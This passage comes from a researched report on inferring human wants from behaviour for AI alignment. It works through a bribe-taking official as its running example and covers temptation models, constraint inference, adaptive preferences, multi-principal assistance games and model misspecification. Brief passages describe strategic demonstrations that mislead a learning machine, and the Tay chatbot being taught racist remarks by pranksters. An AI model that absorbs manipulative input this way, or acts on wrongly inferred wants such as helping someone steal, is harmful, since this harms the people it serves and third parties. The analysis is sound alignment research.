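of its full value, where $k$ sets the strength of the effect. With $k=1$ and delays in days, someone prefers $100 now to $110 tomorrow, but prefers $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30. When the thirtieth day arrives, they change their mind and take the $100.

Evans and colleagues place an agent on a map with a vegetarian café and two branches of a doughnut shop. The shortest way to the café passes one of the branches. A naive agent, who doesn't foresee her change of mind, sets off for the café, reaches the doughnuts and gives in. A sophisticated agent foresees this and takes a longer route. In one test the agent eats doughnuts on two trips out of three and takes the long way to the café on the other. A standard model fits this as a preference for doughnuts, with the café trip as noise. A model that includes temptation gives a probability of 0.59 that the agent prefers the café.

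Of 50 people who saw the same three visits, 27 (54%) also said the café. Neither that share nor the model's figure is much better than even. The results show that the most frequent choice need not be the preferred one, but they support the café only weakly. The agent is imaginary and has no true preference to check, so the test compares the model's answer with other people's opinions. Evans and colleagues name better standards as a priority for future work.

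When people explained a single trip in their own words, without knowing the agent's tastes or knowledge, they often mentioned false beliefs. For example, one person suggested that the agent took the long route to the café because it had been heading for the noodle shop and found it closed. The model and the people agreed on the three most plausible kinds of explanation.

Steinhardt and Evans give another case, in which Alice has nine days to finish a tedious paper and starts on the last day. After six days, a model that allows only for random mistakes assigns a very high probability to her not caring about the paper. When she finishes it, the model treats her behaviour as mostly noise, and the probability returns roughly to its starting value. A model that allows for hyperbolic discounting never assigns a high probability to her not caring.

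But anyone modelling temptation still has to decide what counts as temptation. Steinhardt and Evans describe Bob, a long-term smoker who would go on smoking even if an effective treatment existed, perhaps because he expects to relapse. The theory that Bob values smoking correctly predicts his behaviour in a wide range of circumstances, but they think it may still be false. They say that people judge such cases from their experience of addiction, which is hard to write into a model.

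Uncertainty about circumstances can also help an observer. *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning* (2021) analyses one-off choices between two actions by someone who isn't sure of the facts and must weigh one kind of mistake against another. The preferences behind such choices are easier to identify when the decision is more uncertain, even if the person doesn't decide optimally. A doctor's decision reveals much more about how she weighs a missed disease against needless treatment when the case is doubtful than when it is obvious. The superior's threat has the opposite effect on the official, because it makes his decision so clear-cut that a devoted father and a greedy man act almost alike.

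### Bribes that never enter the record

Gaps in the record can make a greedy man look like a devoted father, the reverse of the error that coercion causes. If five months pass after the waiver without a visible bribe, an observer who thinks the record is complete assigns a probability of 0.987 to schooling, however many bribes the official conceals. The correct probability is 0.70 if he conceals half his bribes, as in the earlier calculation, and 0.39 if he conceals nine in ten. If he conceals them all, it is 0.333, because the five months then provide no evidence about his goal.

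These gaps are systematic, so larger samples would not fill them. Steinhardt and Evans make the same point about internet companies, which have years of data on individual users but only on what those users do online. The data may show that a student read course notes every evening but not the exam she was preparing for. The problem is worse for bribery, because the official decides which of his actions to hide.

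### Inferring constraints along with rewards

The main remedy is to infer what stops people as well as what they want. A constraint, in this work, is a set of situations and actions that the person must avoid, whether because of a law, a wall or a weak engine. Scobee and Sastry (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, start with a known reward function $R$ and look for the constraints that best explain how the person's behaviour departs from it. Under a set of constraints $C$, a path $\xi$ has the probability

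$$P(\xi\mid C)=\frac{e^{R(\xi)}}{Z(C)}\quad\text{if } C \text{ permits } \xi,\ \text{and } 0 \text{ otherwise}$$

where $Z(C)$ adds up $e^{R}$ over all the permitted paths. Forbidding a path that nobody took makes $Z(C)$ smaller and every remaining path more probable. The best constraint is therefore the one that removes the most probability without ruling out anything the person did. If a short cut would have earned a driver a high reward and she never takes it, then something is probably blocking it.

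If there were no limit on the possible constraints, the best explanation would forbid everything the person didn't do. To avoid this, Scobee and Sastry add one simple constraint at a time, always the one that removes the most remaining probability, and stop when the next one would barely improve the fit. They tested the method on 16 volunteers who walked across a room. They first used walks through the empty room to learn a reward function for covering the distance, then placed an obstacle on the floor and recorded new walks. The program correctly inferred an obstacle in the middle of the room, but it also inferred three blocked squares that did not exist.

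How quickly the method detects pressure on the official depends on his motive, which the observer doesn't know. If he wanted only the schooling paid for and could refuse freely, five bribes after the waiver would have a probability of 0.0014. Adding a constraint that forbids refusal raises this to 1, a factor of 710. If he loves cash, the same constraint improves the fit by a factor of only 4.8. Once refusal is forbidden, the bribes have a probability of 1 under every motive. In the experiment with the obstacle, Scobee and Sastry could first watch people in the empty room. Watching the official before the superior arrived doesn't help in the same way, because all three motives fitted those months equally well.

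The method also requires every demonstration to obey the constraint, so a single refusal rules out the hypothesis that the coerced official cannot refuse. He still refuses 11.9% of the time, which makes the chance of at least one refusal 47% within five months and 78% within a year.

Later work removes some of the other restrictions. McPherson, Stocking and Sastry (2021), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference from Stochastic Demonstrations*, extend the method to settings with chance events and also estimate the person's tolerance for risk, which would matter for an official who may meet an inspector. Anwar, Malik and colleagues (2020), in *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, replace the list of possible constraints with a neural network that learns which actions to avoid, without needing to know the transition probabilities. In their example, the lower of two bridges is on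 the shorter route, but the expert takes the upper one because there is a lion on the lower. A learner can infer that it should avoid the lower bridge without knowing about the lion.

In experiments by Anwar and colleagues, a simulated four-legged robot learned from an expert not to cross a certain line. The researchers then gave the learned constraint to a robot of a different shape with a different task, and to a four-legged robot with two legs disabled. Both reached the expert's level. Constraints from two simpler methods also kept the robots from crossing the line, but they ruled out so much else that the robots did worse than if they had ignored the constraint. These results are evidence that a program can learn a rule from one agent and apply it to others, though the method requires knowing the reward in advance. *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*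 (2024) covers further developments, including methods for groups of agents.

### Forbidden or merely disliked

One of the simpler methods that Anwar and colleagues used for comparison turns a constraint into a reward:

$$\bar r(s,a)=r(s,a)+\log\zeta(s,a)$$

Here $\zeta$ is close to 1 for permitted actions, which leaves their reward almost unchanged, and close to 0 for forbidden ones, which pushes their reward towards minus infinity. In the mathematics of IRL, an action someone cannot take is therefore the same as one they dislike without limit.

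A strong but finite dislike is almost as hard to tell from a prohibition. Suppose that, with the fee due, the official never borrows the missing 200. Banks may refuse to lend to him, or he may hate debt so much that a loan would be worth $-10$ to him. In the second case he would borrow about once in 82,000 months, so either way he would almost certainly go a hundred months without a loan. A machine that arranged a loan for him could help him in the first case but would distress him in the second.

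Pressure that falls short of a prohibition can also produce the same behaviour as a different set of wants. Suppose a second official is free to refuse bribes but values the extra 200 at 3 units instead of 2. He loses 1 unit by taking a bribe, so his net gain is 2 units and he takes 88.1% of the bribes he is offered, just like the coerced father. No record of their bribes, however long, would distinguish the two men. An observer would have to see what each of them does when the superior leaves, which is the kind of test that studies of real officials attempt, or find out about the superior in some other way.

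Without that, the observer can still allow for pressure. Suppose the observer assigns a prior probability of 5% to a threat that lowers the reward for refusing by 3, whatever the official's motive. After five bribes, the probability of the threat is 23% and the probability of schooling is 0.054. The probability of schooling is still low, but it is sixteen times as high as for an observer who rules the threat out, and further evidence about the office could raise it quickly.

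Someone who allows for circumstances by always supposing a hidden threat can explain away any amount of greed, and officials accused of corruption have an obvious interest in that explanation. Shared circumstances also cannot explain differences between people. If ten officials have the same wage and the same superior but only three take bribes, those three must differ from the rest in some way, perhaps in what they want.

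### How people judge each other

The 2007 psychology paper on inverse planning found that a program can approximate people's judgments about goals. Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum found the same in *Action Understanding as Inverse Planning* (2009), with animated figures moving through simple mazes. Baker and colleagues (2017) extended the approach to figures that cannot see everything around them, so the program must infer what they believe as well as what they want. The program's inferences closely matched people's judgments in two experiments.

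These results suggest that people allow for circumstances quite well, at least when the circumstances are visible walls. An experiment by Edward Jones and Victor Harris, *The Attribution of Attitudes* (1967), suggests that they do much worse with social pressure. Students read an essay for or against Fidel Castro's Cuba and then rated the writer's real attitude on a scale from 10 (against) to 70 (in favour). Average ratings were about 60 for favourable essays and 17 for hostile ones when students believed that the writer had chosen the side, and about 44 and 23 when they believed that an instructor had assigned it. About half of the difference between favourable and hostile essays therefore remained even when students knew that the writers had no choice.

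Some of the remaining difference may be reasonable, since a persuasive essay could be a sign of a willing writer. But if people generally count only half of the pressure on others, they will badly misjudge the official. Suppose an observer knows about the superior but treats the loss of the job as 1.5 units instead of 3. After five bribes, this observer puts schooling at 0.065, while one who counts the pressure in full puts it at 0.225. A machine that learned from human judges how to infer motives would also learn this error.

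### Clicks taken for wants

Companies already infer what people want from what they do, on a very large scale. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and colleagues (2023), in *The Inversion Problem*, imagine a smart pantry that learns your tastes from what you eat. You have a weakness for Doritos, so you buy only small bags to limit how many you eat. The pantry records that you always finish them and orders bigger bags, then more of them, and you end up eating far more than you want to. It predicts what you will eat very accurately, and more data would improve its predictions, but the data would not show whether you are glad to have eaten the Doritos.

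Kleinberg and colleagues call this an inversion problem, because the designer has to work backwards from behaviour to a mental state. Submarine crews solve a similar problem with sonar when they use the physics of sound in water to turn the return times of echoes into distances. The equivalent for people would be a theory of how wants turn into actions, and Kleinberg and colleagues complain that designers mostly leave it out. They find the same fault in programs that learn to read X-rays from radiologists' past diagnoses. Radiologists may make up to 25% more errors at the end of a shift than at the beginning, but as far as Kleinberg and colleagues know, none of these programs takes tiredness into account.

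Kleinberg and colleagues' main real-world example is a 2022 audit of Facebook by Agan and colleagues. Facebook's Feed, which ranks friends' posts by how likely the user is to engage with them, ranked Black friends' posts lower for White users and White friends' posts lower for Black users. In India, it ranked Muslim friends' posts lower for Hindu users. The pattern remained after the researchers controlled for users' interest in the content, yet when asked, users said they valued both groups' posts about equally. The algorithm that suggests new friends, a choice people make more deliberately, did not show the same pattern. In a laboratory version, time pressure seemed to increase the bias. Kleinberg and colleagues conclude that the Feed had learned from quick, automatic clicks as if they were considered preferences.

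One remedy is to compare kinds of behaviour. A click may be automatic, while reading an article to the end or commenting on it is more deliberate, so posts that attract many clicks but few readers need closer examination. Companies can also survey a small sample of users and apply what they learn to the rest. Search engineers have had modest success in correcting for one habit, people's tendency to click on results near the top of the page even when better ones lie further down, which they measured by tracking eye movements. But even the least automatic behaviour recorded may be partly automatic. Correcting for that requires a mathematical theory of how much automatic choices distort the evidence of what people want, and Kleinberg and colleagues say that such theories are mostly missing.

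They define a preference as what a person would choose with more deliberation. That definition suits the pantry and the Feed, where the pressure comes from the person's own impulses. It would not help with the official, who takes the envelope after thinking carefully about his superior, his job and his family.

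## The case that an inferred want is not enough to act on

Even if a machine knew exactly why the official takes bribes, it would still have to decide whether to serve the want behind them, how to do so, and who may be made worse off as a result. Critics of preference-based approaches argue that no amount of information about what the official wants can settle these questions.

### A decent goal and a bad means

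An official who wants the schooling paid for has a goal that almost anyone would be glad to help with. The trouble is the 200, which comes from someone else. Suppose that paying it costs a poor applicant 2 units and a rich one 0.5. A machine that adds up what each option is worth to both people gets these totals:

| Option | Official | Poor applicant | Total | Rich applicant | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
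| He takes the bribe | 1 | $-2$ | $-1$ | $-0.5$ | 0.5 |
| He refuses it | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| The machine applies for the scholarship | 1.5 | 0 | 1.5 | 0 | 1.5 |

The scholarship is the best option whether the applicant is rich or poor, as Russell would hope. But if there is no scholarship, the machine turns down the poor applicant's bribe and helps collect the rich applicant's. Most people would say that a passport official should not take bribes from anyone, however little the payer minds.

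Someone who favours adding up gains and losses could reply that the table leaves out other applicants, who wait longer, and citizens, who lose some trust in the office. Including them might well turn the total against the bribe, but the result would then depend on estimates of many small losses.

The applicant's conduct is also poor evidence of what she loses. Her payment shows that the passport is worth more to her than 200, but she would rather have had it for nothing. Behaviour also can't show that one unit of reward for her equals one unit for the official, because it doesn't fix the scale of either person's rewards. Tan Zhi-Xuan, Micah Carroll, Matija Franklin and Hal Ashton argue in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* that any comparison of this kind between people needs a moral justification, which a theory of utility cannot supply.

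### Enjoying power over applicants

If the official takes bribes because he enjoys his power over the applicants, finding him another way to satisfy this want is no improvement. A machine trying to help him might suggest that he lose their forms or keep them waiting in the rain.

In his 2019 book *Human Compatible*, Russell gives a simple model of such wants. A person's overall utility is their own well-being plus a multiple of someone else's:

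$$U_{\text{official}}=w_{\text{official}}+C\,w_{\text{applicant}}$$

If $C$ is positive, the official cares about the applicant, and if it is negative, he is better off when she suffers. With $C=-1$, the poor applicant's loss of 2 benefits him by 2. Subtracting 1 for risk and distaste leaves the bribe worth 1 to him, as in the original example. Such people exist. Edge's *Antisocial Preferences* describes experiments with "money burning" and similar games, in which some players make others worse off even at a cost to themselves.

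Adding up utilities does not reliably protect the applicant. The official gains a net 1 and the applicant loses 2, so the total is $-1$ and the machine would oppose the bribe. But if one colleague enjoys watching just as much as the official and runs no risk, that adds 2, and the machine would no longer oppose the bribe because the total is now $+1$.

The economist John Harsanyi, who helped formalise this kind of adding up, rejected such results. In a 1977 essay on morality and rational behaviour, he excluded sadism, envy, resentment and malice from the sum. He argued that utilitarianism rests on goodwill towards other people, and that goodwill towards one person cannot oblige anyone to help him hurt another. A malicious person's other wants still count. In the example, this means setting $C$ to zero. The bribe is then worth $-1$ to the official and nothing to his colleague, and the total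 is $-3$. Russell is sympathetic, and suggests that designers of machines could legitimately discount malice in this way.

One objection comes from other utilitarians. The philosopher J. J. C. Smart imagined a universe whose only inhabitant delights in the false belief that others are in torment. Smart thought this universe better than an empty one, since the delight harms nobody. On his view, malice is bad because of its consequences, so an official who only daydreams about humiliating applicants loses something if the machine ignores his pleasure.

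It is also hard to say which wants are antisocial. An applicant who has paid a bribe may resent the official and want him punished, which would make him worse off, but she may also be demanding justice. Envy is even harder to classify. Russell adds terms for envy, $E$, and pride, $P$, which depend on the gap between the two people's well-being, and the multiple on the applicant's well-being becomes $C-E-P$. An official with $C=0.3$ and $E+P=0.5$ cares about her, but the multiple is $-0.2$, so on balance he prefers her to be worse off. People value much of what they buy partly because others don't have it, so a machine that excluded every such want would ignore many ordinary ones.

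The exclusion also depends on knowing the motive, which the evidence may not reveal. If the official takes five bribes in a row after the waiver, and can refuse freely, love of cash and enjoyment of the act each have a probability of about 0.4985. Excluding malice makes the bribe worth $+1$ to him in one case and $-1$ in the other. The average is almost exactly zero, which gives the machine almost no basis for judging whether the bribe is good for him.

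### Wanting little because little was available

Some people's wants are a poor guide because they are too modest. In *Sour Grapes* (1983), the philosopher Jon Elster studied people who stop wanting what they cannot have, like the fox in the fable who decides that the grapes out of his reach are sour. The economist and philosopher Amartya Sen similarly argued that people who have been deprived for a long time often adjust their hopes to what seems possible, so a measure based on satisfied desires understates their deprivation. He cited a survey in Bengal in 1944, the year after a famine, in which only about one in forty widows described their health as poor or indifferent, compared with nearly half of the widowers, but he did not conclude that the widows were healthier.

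Suppose that an official grew up in a village where nobody finished school. He never expected to afford school for his children, so paying the fee is worth 0.4 units to him instead of 2. The bribe is worth $0.4-1=-0.6$, so he refuses it 64.6% of the time. The scholarship, with its trouble and disclosure, is worth $0.4-0.5=-0.1$, so a machine that has inferred his wants perfectly does not apply for it. The machine does apply for a colleague who expected more from life. It has inferred both men's wants correctly, but it gives the least help to the children with the worst prospects.

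A common remedy is to serve the wants people would have if they knew more and thought more carefully, which Harsanyi called their true preferences. This works if the official underestimates what schooling would do for his children, but less well if he knows the facts and has stopped caring. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out that wants which adapt to an oppressive environment are no better informed than the ones they replaced, so information alone does not show which set to serve. Averaging over a person's past, present and future wants doesn't solve the problem either, because someone has to choose the weights.

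People also learn to live happily within their means, and a machine that dismissed every modest want as a symptom of deprivation would be insufferable. Elster distinguished deliberately shaping one's own desires from having them change without noticing. He also thought that a want that changed only because options disappeared should tend to change back when the options return, whereas one that changed through experience should not. A machine could look for this reversal, but only once the options are available again, for example after somebody has made the school affordable.

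### Refusing out of duty

So far, this report has assumed that an action with a better reward is better for the official. Sen attacked this assumption in his 1977 essay "Rational Fools". Peter and Schmid (2005), in *Symposium on Rationality and Commitment*, say that his argument depends on distinguishing three kinds of motive, which are self-interest, sympathy and commitment. Someone acts from sympathy if another person's suffering makes them feel worse. They act from commitment if the suffering doesn't make them feel worse, but they think it is wrong and are ready to do something about it. Commitment "drives a wedge between personal choice and personal welfare", according to a passage quoted in *Amartya Sen's commitments* (2012).

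Suppose that the fee is due and a bribe would leave the official 1 unit better off, but he thinks taking it would betray his office. He refuses in 95% of months. The observer computes $\log(0.05/0.95)=-2.94$ and concludes that the bribe is worth $-2.94$ to him. Anyone who wants to keep the original benefit and cost can add a term for duty:

$$2-1-3.94=-2.94$$

The extended reward function predicts his refusals perfectly, so in that sense it accounts for commitment. A machine that uses it to help him faces three difficulties.

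A large enough benefit can outweigh the term. If a larger bribe brought him a benefit of 8 units, the function would give it a value of 3.06 and predict that he takes it 95.5% of the time. He might, but many people with a sense of duty take it to mean that no sum is enough.

The duty term also has to specify whose bribes count. If it covers only the official's own actions, the machine can take the bribe for him and pay the school without affecting the term. If it covers everyone's bribes, the function gives a higher score for taking one bribe to prevent two others than for refusing it. A duty not to take bribes usually fits neither version. Philosophers call such a duty agent-relative because it gives each person an aim about their own conduct. Peacock argues that commitment and agent-relativity are connected, though Sen never spelled out how.

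Finally, the official may be acting as if he had wants that he does not have. Suppose that he and a colleague each gain 1 unit by taking a bribe, but each loses 1.5 units when the other takes one, because it damages the office's reputation. Each man is better off by 1 unit if he takes the bribe, whatever the other does. Yet if both take bribes, each ends up with $-0.5$, and if both refuse, each has 0. They would do better by their own standards if both behaved as though a bribe were worth $-1$. An observer who saw them refuse 73.1% of the time would infer $-1$, when the true figure is $+1$. Sen was interested in this kind of rule-following. According to Peacock's *Conclusion*, the final chapter of a book on Sen's work, Sen came to reject the idea that a person's choices must always serve some goal of their own.

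Economists have resisted Sen's account of commitment. In his best-known example, two boys find a large apple and a small one. One boy invites the other to choose, then gets angry when his friend takes the large apple. The angry boy says he would have taken the small one himself. Sen takes the anger as evidence that he would have done so to follow a rule of politeness, not to please his friend. The economist Geoffrey Brennan doubted that the example shows commitment at all. It does seem open to a more ordinary reading, in which the boy wants both the large apple and a reputation for good manners.

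Sen's broader complaint was that economists use a single ranking to represent a person's interests, welfare, moral views and actual choices. "Can one preference ordering do all these things?" he asked, in a passage reproduced in *Sen on Economic Rationality* (2006). Harsanyi used two rankings, and Heath (1988) quotes his distinction between personal preferences, which favour oneself and one's associates, and moral preferences, which are meant to give everyone's interests equal weight. Heath thinks people hardly ever judge from moral preferences alone.

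A richer reward function can therefore reproduce the official's refusals, but it does not show which of its terms measure how well his life goes. To help him, a machine has to keep those terms separate from his duties. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest modelling human decisions as a process of evaluating the options by each value separately, combining the evaluations where possible, and then choosing. Some values could take absolute priority over others, and some options could remain impossible to rank. They add that ordinary reward functions represent promises poorly, because a reward that depends only on the current situation cannot reflect a broken oath unless the description of the situation includes the oath.

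### Standards that come with a role

Their main proposal is that a machine should follow the standards appropriate to its job instead of aiming to satisfy people's preferences. It should treat what people want as evidence about their values. The standards for a self-driving car include the rules of the road, and those for a general assistant follow from an ideal of good assistance. They describe several features of that ideal, which fit the different versions of the official quite well.

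A good assistant is never certain that it knows what someone wants, so it would ask the official before applying for the scholarship. When a choice is hard, it helps him understand the options and leaves the decision to him. It lets people's values change without pushing them, so it could show the man from the village what schooling might offer his children. It also respects other people, so it might try to dissuade the official from humiliating an applicant, and would refuse to help if he insisted. It rules out a bribe from the rich applicant from the start, whatever the totals in the table.

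Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that developers already work this way without saying so. The people who rate a chatbot's answers during training usually judge whether an answer is helpful, harmless or true, rather than saying what they want for themselves.

The obvious worry is that roles can be corrupt. In the office with the new superior, the accepted standard for a passport official is to collect bribes and pass on a share. The proposed answer is that everyone with a stake should negotiate the standards on fair terms and adopt only those that nobody could reasonably reject. Passport applicants could reasonably reject the superior's standard. Where negotiation is impossible, designers could work out what people would have agreed to, but the result depends heavily on who does this, and the proposal still lacks a general method for it.

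A defender of preferences can also reply that Russell defines preferences to include everything a person might care about, including how officials ought to behave. If the applicants think bribery is wrong, that view is added to the sum with all the other preferences. But the ban on bribes would then depend on how many people hold that view and how strongly, so it would weaken in a country where people had grown used to paying bribes.

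The second reply is a theorem that Harsanyi proved in 1955. Suppose that every person, and the machine too, obeys the usual axioms for rational choice under risk, and that they all share the same beliefs. Suppose also that the machine prefers one prospect to another whenever everybody does. Then its utility function must be a weighted sum of theirs:

$$U(x)=w_1U_1(x)+w_2U_2(x)+\dots+w_nU_n(x)$$

A machine whose role standards don't amount to such a sum must therefore violate one of these conditions, for example by refusing something that everyone wants. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues reject the premises because they think people often cannot rank their options completely and a reasonable agent need not satisfy the axioms. They also accept that one could justify negotiated rules by their good consequences, which would make the two positions more similar than the argument suggests. For bribery, the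 practical difference is that a machine can follow a rule even when nobody knows how much the applicant minds.

### When the machine serves the applicants as well

If the machine works for the official alone, he benefits when it correctly infers what he wants, but that changes when it also works for the applicants. *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues, 2020) extends the single-person assistance game to a machine that observes several people and then maximises the total of their rewards. Each person cares only about their own reward, so each has a reason to mislead the machine.

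Suppose a machine divides its day between an official's paperwork and applicants' questions, and copies the average of what the official and one applicant demonstrate. The official wants it to spend 60% of its time on paperwork, and the applicant wants 20%. If both demonstrate honestly, it spends 40%. But if the official demonstrates 100%, the average rises to the 60% he wants. The applicant's best response is to demonstrate 0%, so the machine spends 50% of its time on paperwork and is badly wrong about what both people want.

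Misleading demonstrations can manipulate methods that match feature counts, including maximum-entropy IRL. Fickinger and colleagues tested such a method with two simulated people on a small grid whose squares had three features. One person liked the first two features. An honest demonstration worked best when the other person liked only the first feature, but a misleading path worked better when the other liked only the third. In a second paper from the same year, Fickinger, Critch and colleagues (2020) show that a program can find the best misleading demonstration quickly, so the difficulty of the calculation does not protect against manipulation.

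A better algorithm would not entirely remove the incentive to act strategically. Allan Gibbard proved in the 1970s that any procedure for collective choice that never rewards strategic behaviour either limits the outcome to two options, lets one person decide, or picks at random between procedures of these kinds. Fickinger and colleagues apply this result to machines that learn from several people's demonstrations.

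They avoid this problem by having the machine learn from actions that matter to the people who take them. Someone who does something they dislike to mislead the machine loses reward immediately. If rewards are whole numbers no larger than $M$, and people give their own demonstration more than $M$ times the weight they give the machine's later action, then honesty is always best. A lie would lose them at least one unit of reward from the demonstration, which outweighs any gain from the machine's later action, since that gain is at most $M$ units.

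Even a smaller penalty can reduce dishonest voting. Suppose three voters choose among three options, with ties broken at random. One voter's values for the options add up to 1, and the other two voters have chosen different options, neither of them her favourite. If she votes honestly, the result is a three-way tie, worth $1/3$ to her on average. If she switches to her second choice, worth $u_2$, it wins. When votes have no other effect, she gains by switching if $u_2>1/3$, which holds for a third of all possible sets of values. When she also receives the option she votes for, whichever option wins, she gains only if $2u_2>u_1+1/3$, where $u_1$ is the value of her favourite. This holds for a ninth of the possible sets.

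Fickinger and colleagues give the example of Tay, a Twitter chatbot that Microsoft released in 2016. Pranksters taught it to make racist remarks within a day. Fickinger and colleagues suggest that this would not have happened if Tay had learned from people's work accounts. A bribe is certainly consequential too, but an official who knows that a machine gives scholarships to people in need can leave the school bill unpaid for a month with little consequence for himself.

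Honesty alone is not enough, either. Suppose that the official values a bribe at 0.6, a legal fee for express service at 0.4 and free service at 0, while the applicant values them at 0, 0.4 and 0.6. The express fee has the highest total, 0.8, but neither person would choose it alone, so a machine that sees only their favourite options would never learn that it is a good compromise. Fickinger and colleagues propose a scheme in which the machine carries out each person's choice only the first time they make it, so that they then reveal their second and third choices. The scheme's guarantee is fairly weak, because with $M$ options the best possible total can be up to roughly $\sqrt{M\log M}$ times the total it achieves.

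### Learning what people value, one value at a time

Some recent work tries to infer people's values separately instead of folding them into a single reward. Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, split the task in two. They first learn what each value means in a given setting. Experts compare pairs of action sequences and say how much better one serves, for example, sustainability, and a neural network turns the comparisons into a reward function for that value. They then use maximum-entropy IRL to infer how much weight each agent gives to each value:

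$$R_j(s,a)=\sum_i w_{j,i}\,R_{v_i}(s,a)$$

Here $R_{v_i}$ is the reward for value $v_i$, which all agents share, and $w_{j,i}$ is the weight that agent $j$ gives it.

The method was tested in two simulations. In one, firefighters in a burning high-rise choose between professionalism (following good practice) and proximity (saving lives at any risk to themselves). In the other, drivers on part of Shanghai's road network weigh sustainability, comfort and efficiency.

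| | Firefighters | Drivers |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the problem | 1,200 states | 714 road segments |
| Comparisons used for each value | 10,000 | 7,000 |
| Preferences predicted correctly from the learned meanings | about 99% | 100% |
| Example of an agent's true weights | 0.2, 0.8 | 0, 0.33, 0.67 |
| Weights inferred for that agent | 0.201, 0.800 | 0.148, 0.405, 0.447 |

Inverse reinforcement learning recovered the firefighters' weights almost exactly. It also reproduced the drivers' routes almost exactly, but some of the weights it inferred for them were less accurate. Roads that save fuel also tend to save time, so a driver who doesn't care about sustainability can seem to care about it a little. The official's bribes are ambiguous in the same way while the fee is due.

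These conditions are favourable because the agents were programs that chose according to weighted values, and the second step used their actual policies instead of a limited record of their actions. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues also assume that everyone agrees on what each value means and that no agent wants less of any value. If respect for applicants is one of the values, the second assumption excludes the official who enjoys humiliating people. Because the weights allow any value to be traded for any other, the method also cannot represent an official who would refuse every bribe, however large.

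Separate rewards are useful for Russell's purposes because a designer can see each one. A machine with one reward for honesty in office and another for care for one's family could score the scholarship high on both and the bribe high only on care for family. The designer could also require a minimum of honesty, whatever weight the official himself gives it.

*Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) presents a related method that sorts a population into groups that weight values similarly and computes a policy for each group. In a passport office, it might find one group that puts family first and another that puts honest service first. Somebody would then have to decide which group's policy the office should follow.

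## How much error in the model of the person can the inference stand?

To infer what the official wants, a machine needs a model of how he chooses, and it must do this before it can weigh his wants against anyone else's. In most of the calculations so far, the official really did follow the Boltzmann formula with $\beta=1$, but real people follow no such formula. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2023) cites a 2021 study by Orsini and colleagues that found observable differences between human data and data generated from the standard models.

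If small errors in the model of the person always produce small errors in the inferred goal, every advance in psychology makes Russell's machine a little safer. But the machine may need a perfect model, which nobody will ever have, if a small error can make it infer the opposite goal.

### What the standard models tolerate

Skalse and Abate describe the problem with two functions. The person's real way of choosing, $g$, turns the true reward function $R^*$ into behaviour. The observer has a model, $f$, and looks for a reward function $R_h$ that would have produced the same behaviour under that model:

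$$f(R_h)=g(R^*)$$

The model is robust to the person's real way of choosing if every $R_h$ that satisfies this equation is close enough to $R^*$. The definition also requires the model to be able to explain any behaviour the person might show, and to give a close enough answer when it is exactly right.

The 2023 paper uses two standards for "close enough". The weaker standard requires $R_h$ and $R^*$ to have the same best policies, and the stricter one requires them to rank all policies in the same order.

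| Observer's model | Errors it tolerates if only the best policies matter | Errors it tolerates if the whole ranking matters |
|---|---|---|
| The person always acts optimally | None | None, and it can fail even when it is right |
| Boltzmann rationality | Any, as long as the person takes the best actions most often and every other action sometimes | Only a wrong $\beta$ |
| Maximum causal entropy | Some, but they have no simple description | Only a wrong weight on randomness |

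The Boltzmann model does well on the weaker standard. If taking the bribe is better for the official, the observer will conclude that it is, whether he takes it in 55% of months or 95%, and whatever the psychological reason. The inference fails for an official who usually gives in to temptation, because the action he chooses most often is not the best one for him.

An observer who correctly infers a person's best action may still rank the other actions wrongly, which matters if the best action becomes unavailable. Suppose the official can also steal from the petty cash. Stealing is worse for him than refusing the bribe, but he sometimes does it on impulse. He takes the bribe in 60% of months, steals in 25% and refuses in 15%. The observer correctly ranks taking the bribe first, but infers that he prefers stealing to refusing by $\log(0.25/0.15)=0.51$ units. If applicants stopped offering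 bribes, a machine that acted on this ranking would help him steal.

A wrong $\beta$ does not change the ranking of the inferred rewards, because it only scales them all by the same factor. It can still do harm when a machine compares people. An observer who assumes that $\beta$ is 0.4 will infer that the bribe is worth 2.5 to the official instead of 1. This exceeds the poor applicant's loss of 2, so a machine that adds up gains and losses would now help the official take her money.

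### Small errors about risk and time

None of the standard models is robust to a wrong discount factor or wrong transition probabilities, even by the weaker standard. In 2023, Skalse and Abate presumed that nearly correct values would at least give a nearly correct ranking, but they left the question for later work.

Skalse and Abate (2024) studied this question in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, and the answer was worse than they had presumed. They used the same scale of disagreement as before, from 0 (identical rankings) to 1 (opposite rankings). If the observer is even slightly wrong about the discount factor or the transition probabilities, none of the standard models can guarantee a disagreement below 0.5, except in environments where actions don't affect what happens next. Most pairs of reward functions disagree by about 0.5, so this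 guarantee is hardly better than picking a reward function at random.

In the official's case, the transition probabilities include his chance of meeting an inspector. Suppose he puts it at 10%, but the observer thinks he puts it at 11%. He takes 73.1% of the bribes, so the observer looks for feelings that would make a bribe worth 1 unit to him at 11%. The answer depends on which feelings the observer is willing to consider:

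| Feelings the observer considers | Feelings that fit the record at 11% | Value of the bribe at 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Only fear of being caught | He loses 9.09 if an inspector comes | 1.09 |
| Any feelings at all | For example, he loses 34 if no inspector comes and gains 266 if one does | $-2$ |

The true value is 1. An observer who assumes that the official can only fear meeting an inspector makes an error of 0.09. An observer who allows for any feeling about the meeting may conclude that the official would be better off refusing. It is implausible that an official would want to meet an inspector, but the Boltzmann model does not rule it out.

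Errors about the discount factor do harm in a similar way, as in the earlier two-state example.

Skalse and Abate also consider small errors of any kind in the predicted behaviour. An official to whom the bribe is worth $+0.01$ takes it 50.25% of the time, and one to whom it is worth $-0.01$ takes it 49.75% of the time. Their preferences are opposite, but an error of half a percentage point in the model could make one look like the other. A short record could do the same, since it would take about 160,000 months of data to tell either official from a coin toss. Excluding very small rewards does not solve the problem, because a reward function can contain large numbers that don't affect any choice, such as a reward of 5 units a month whatever the official does.

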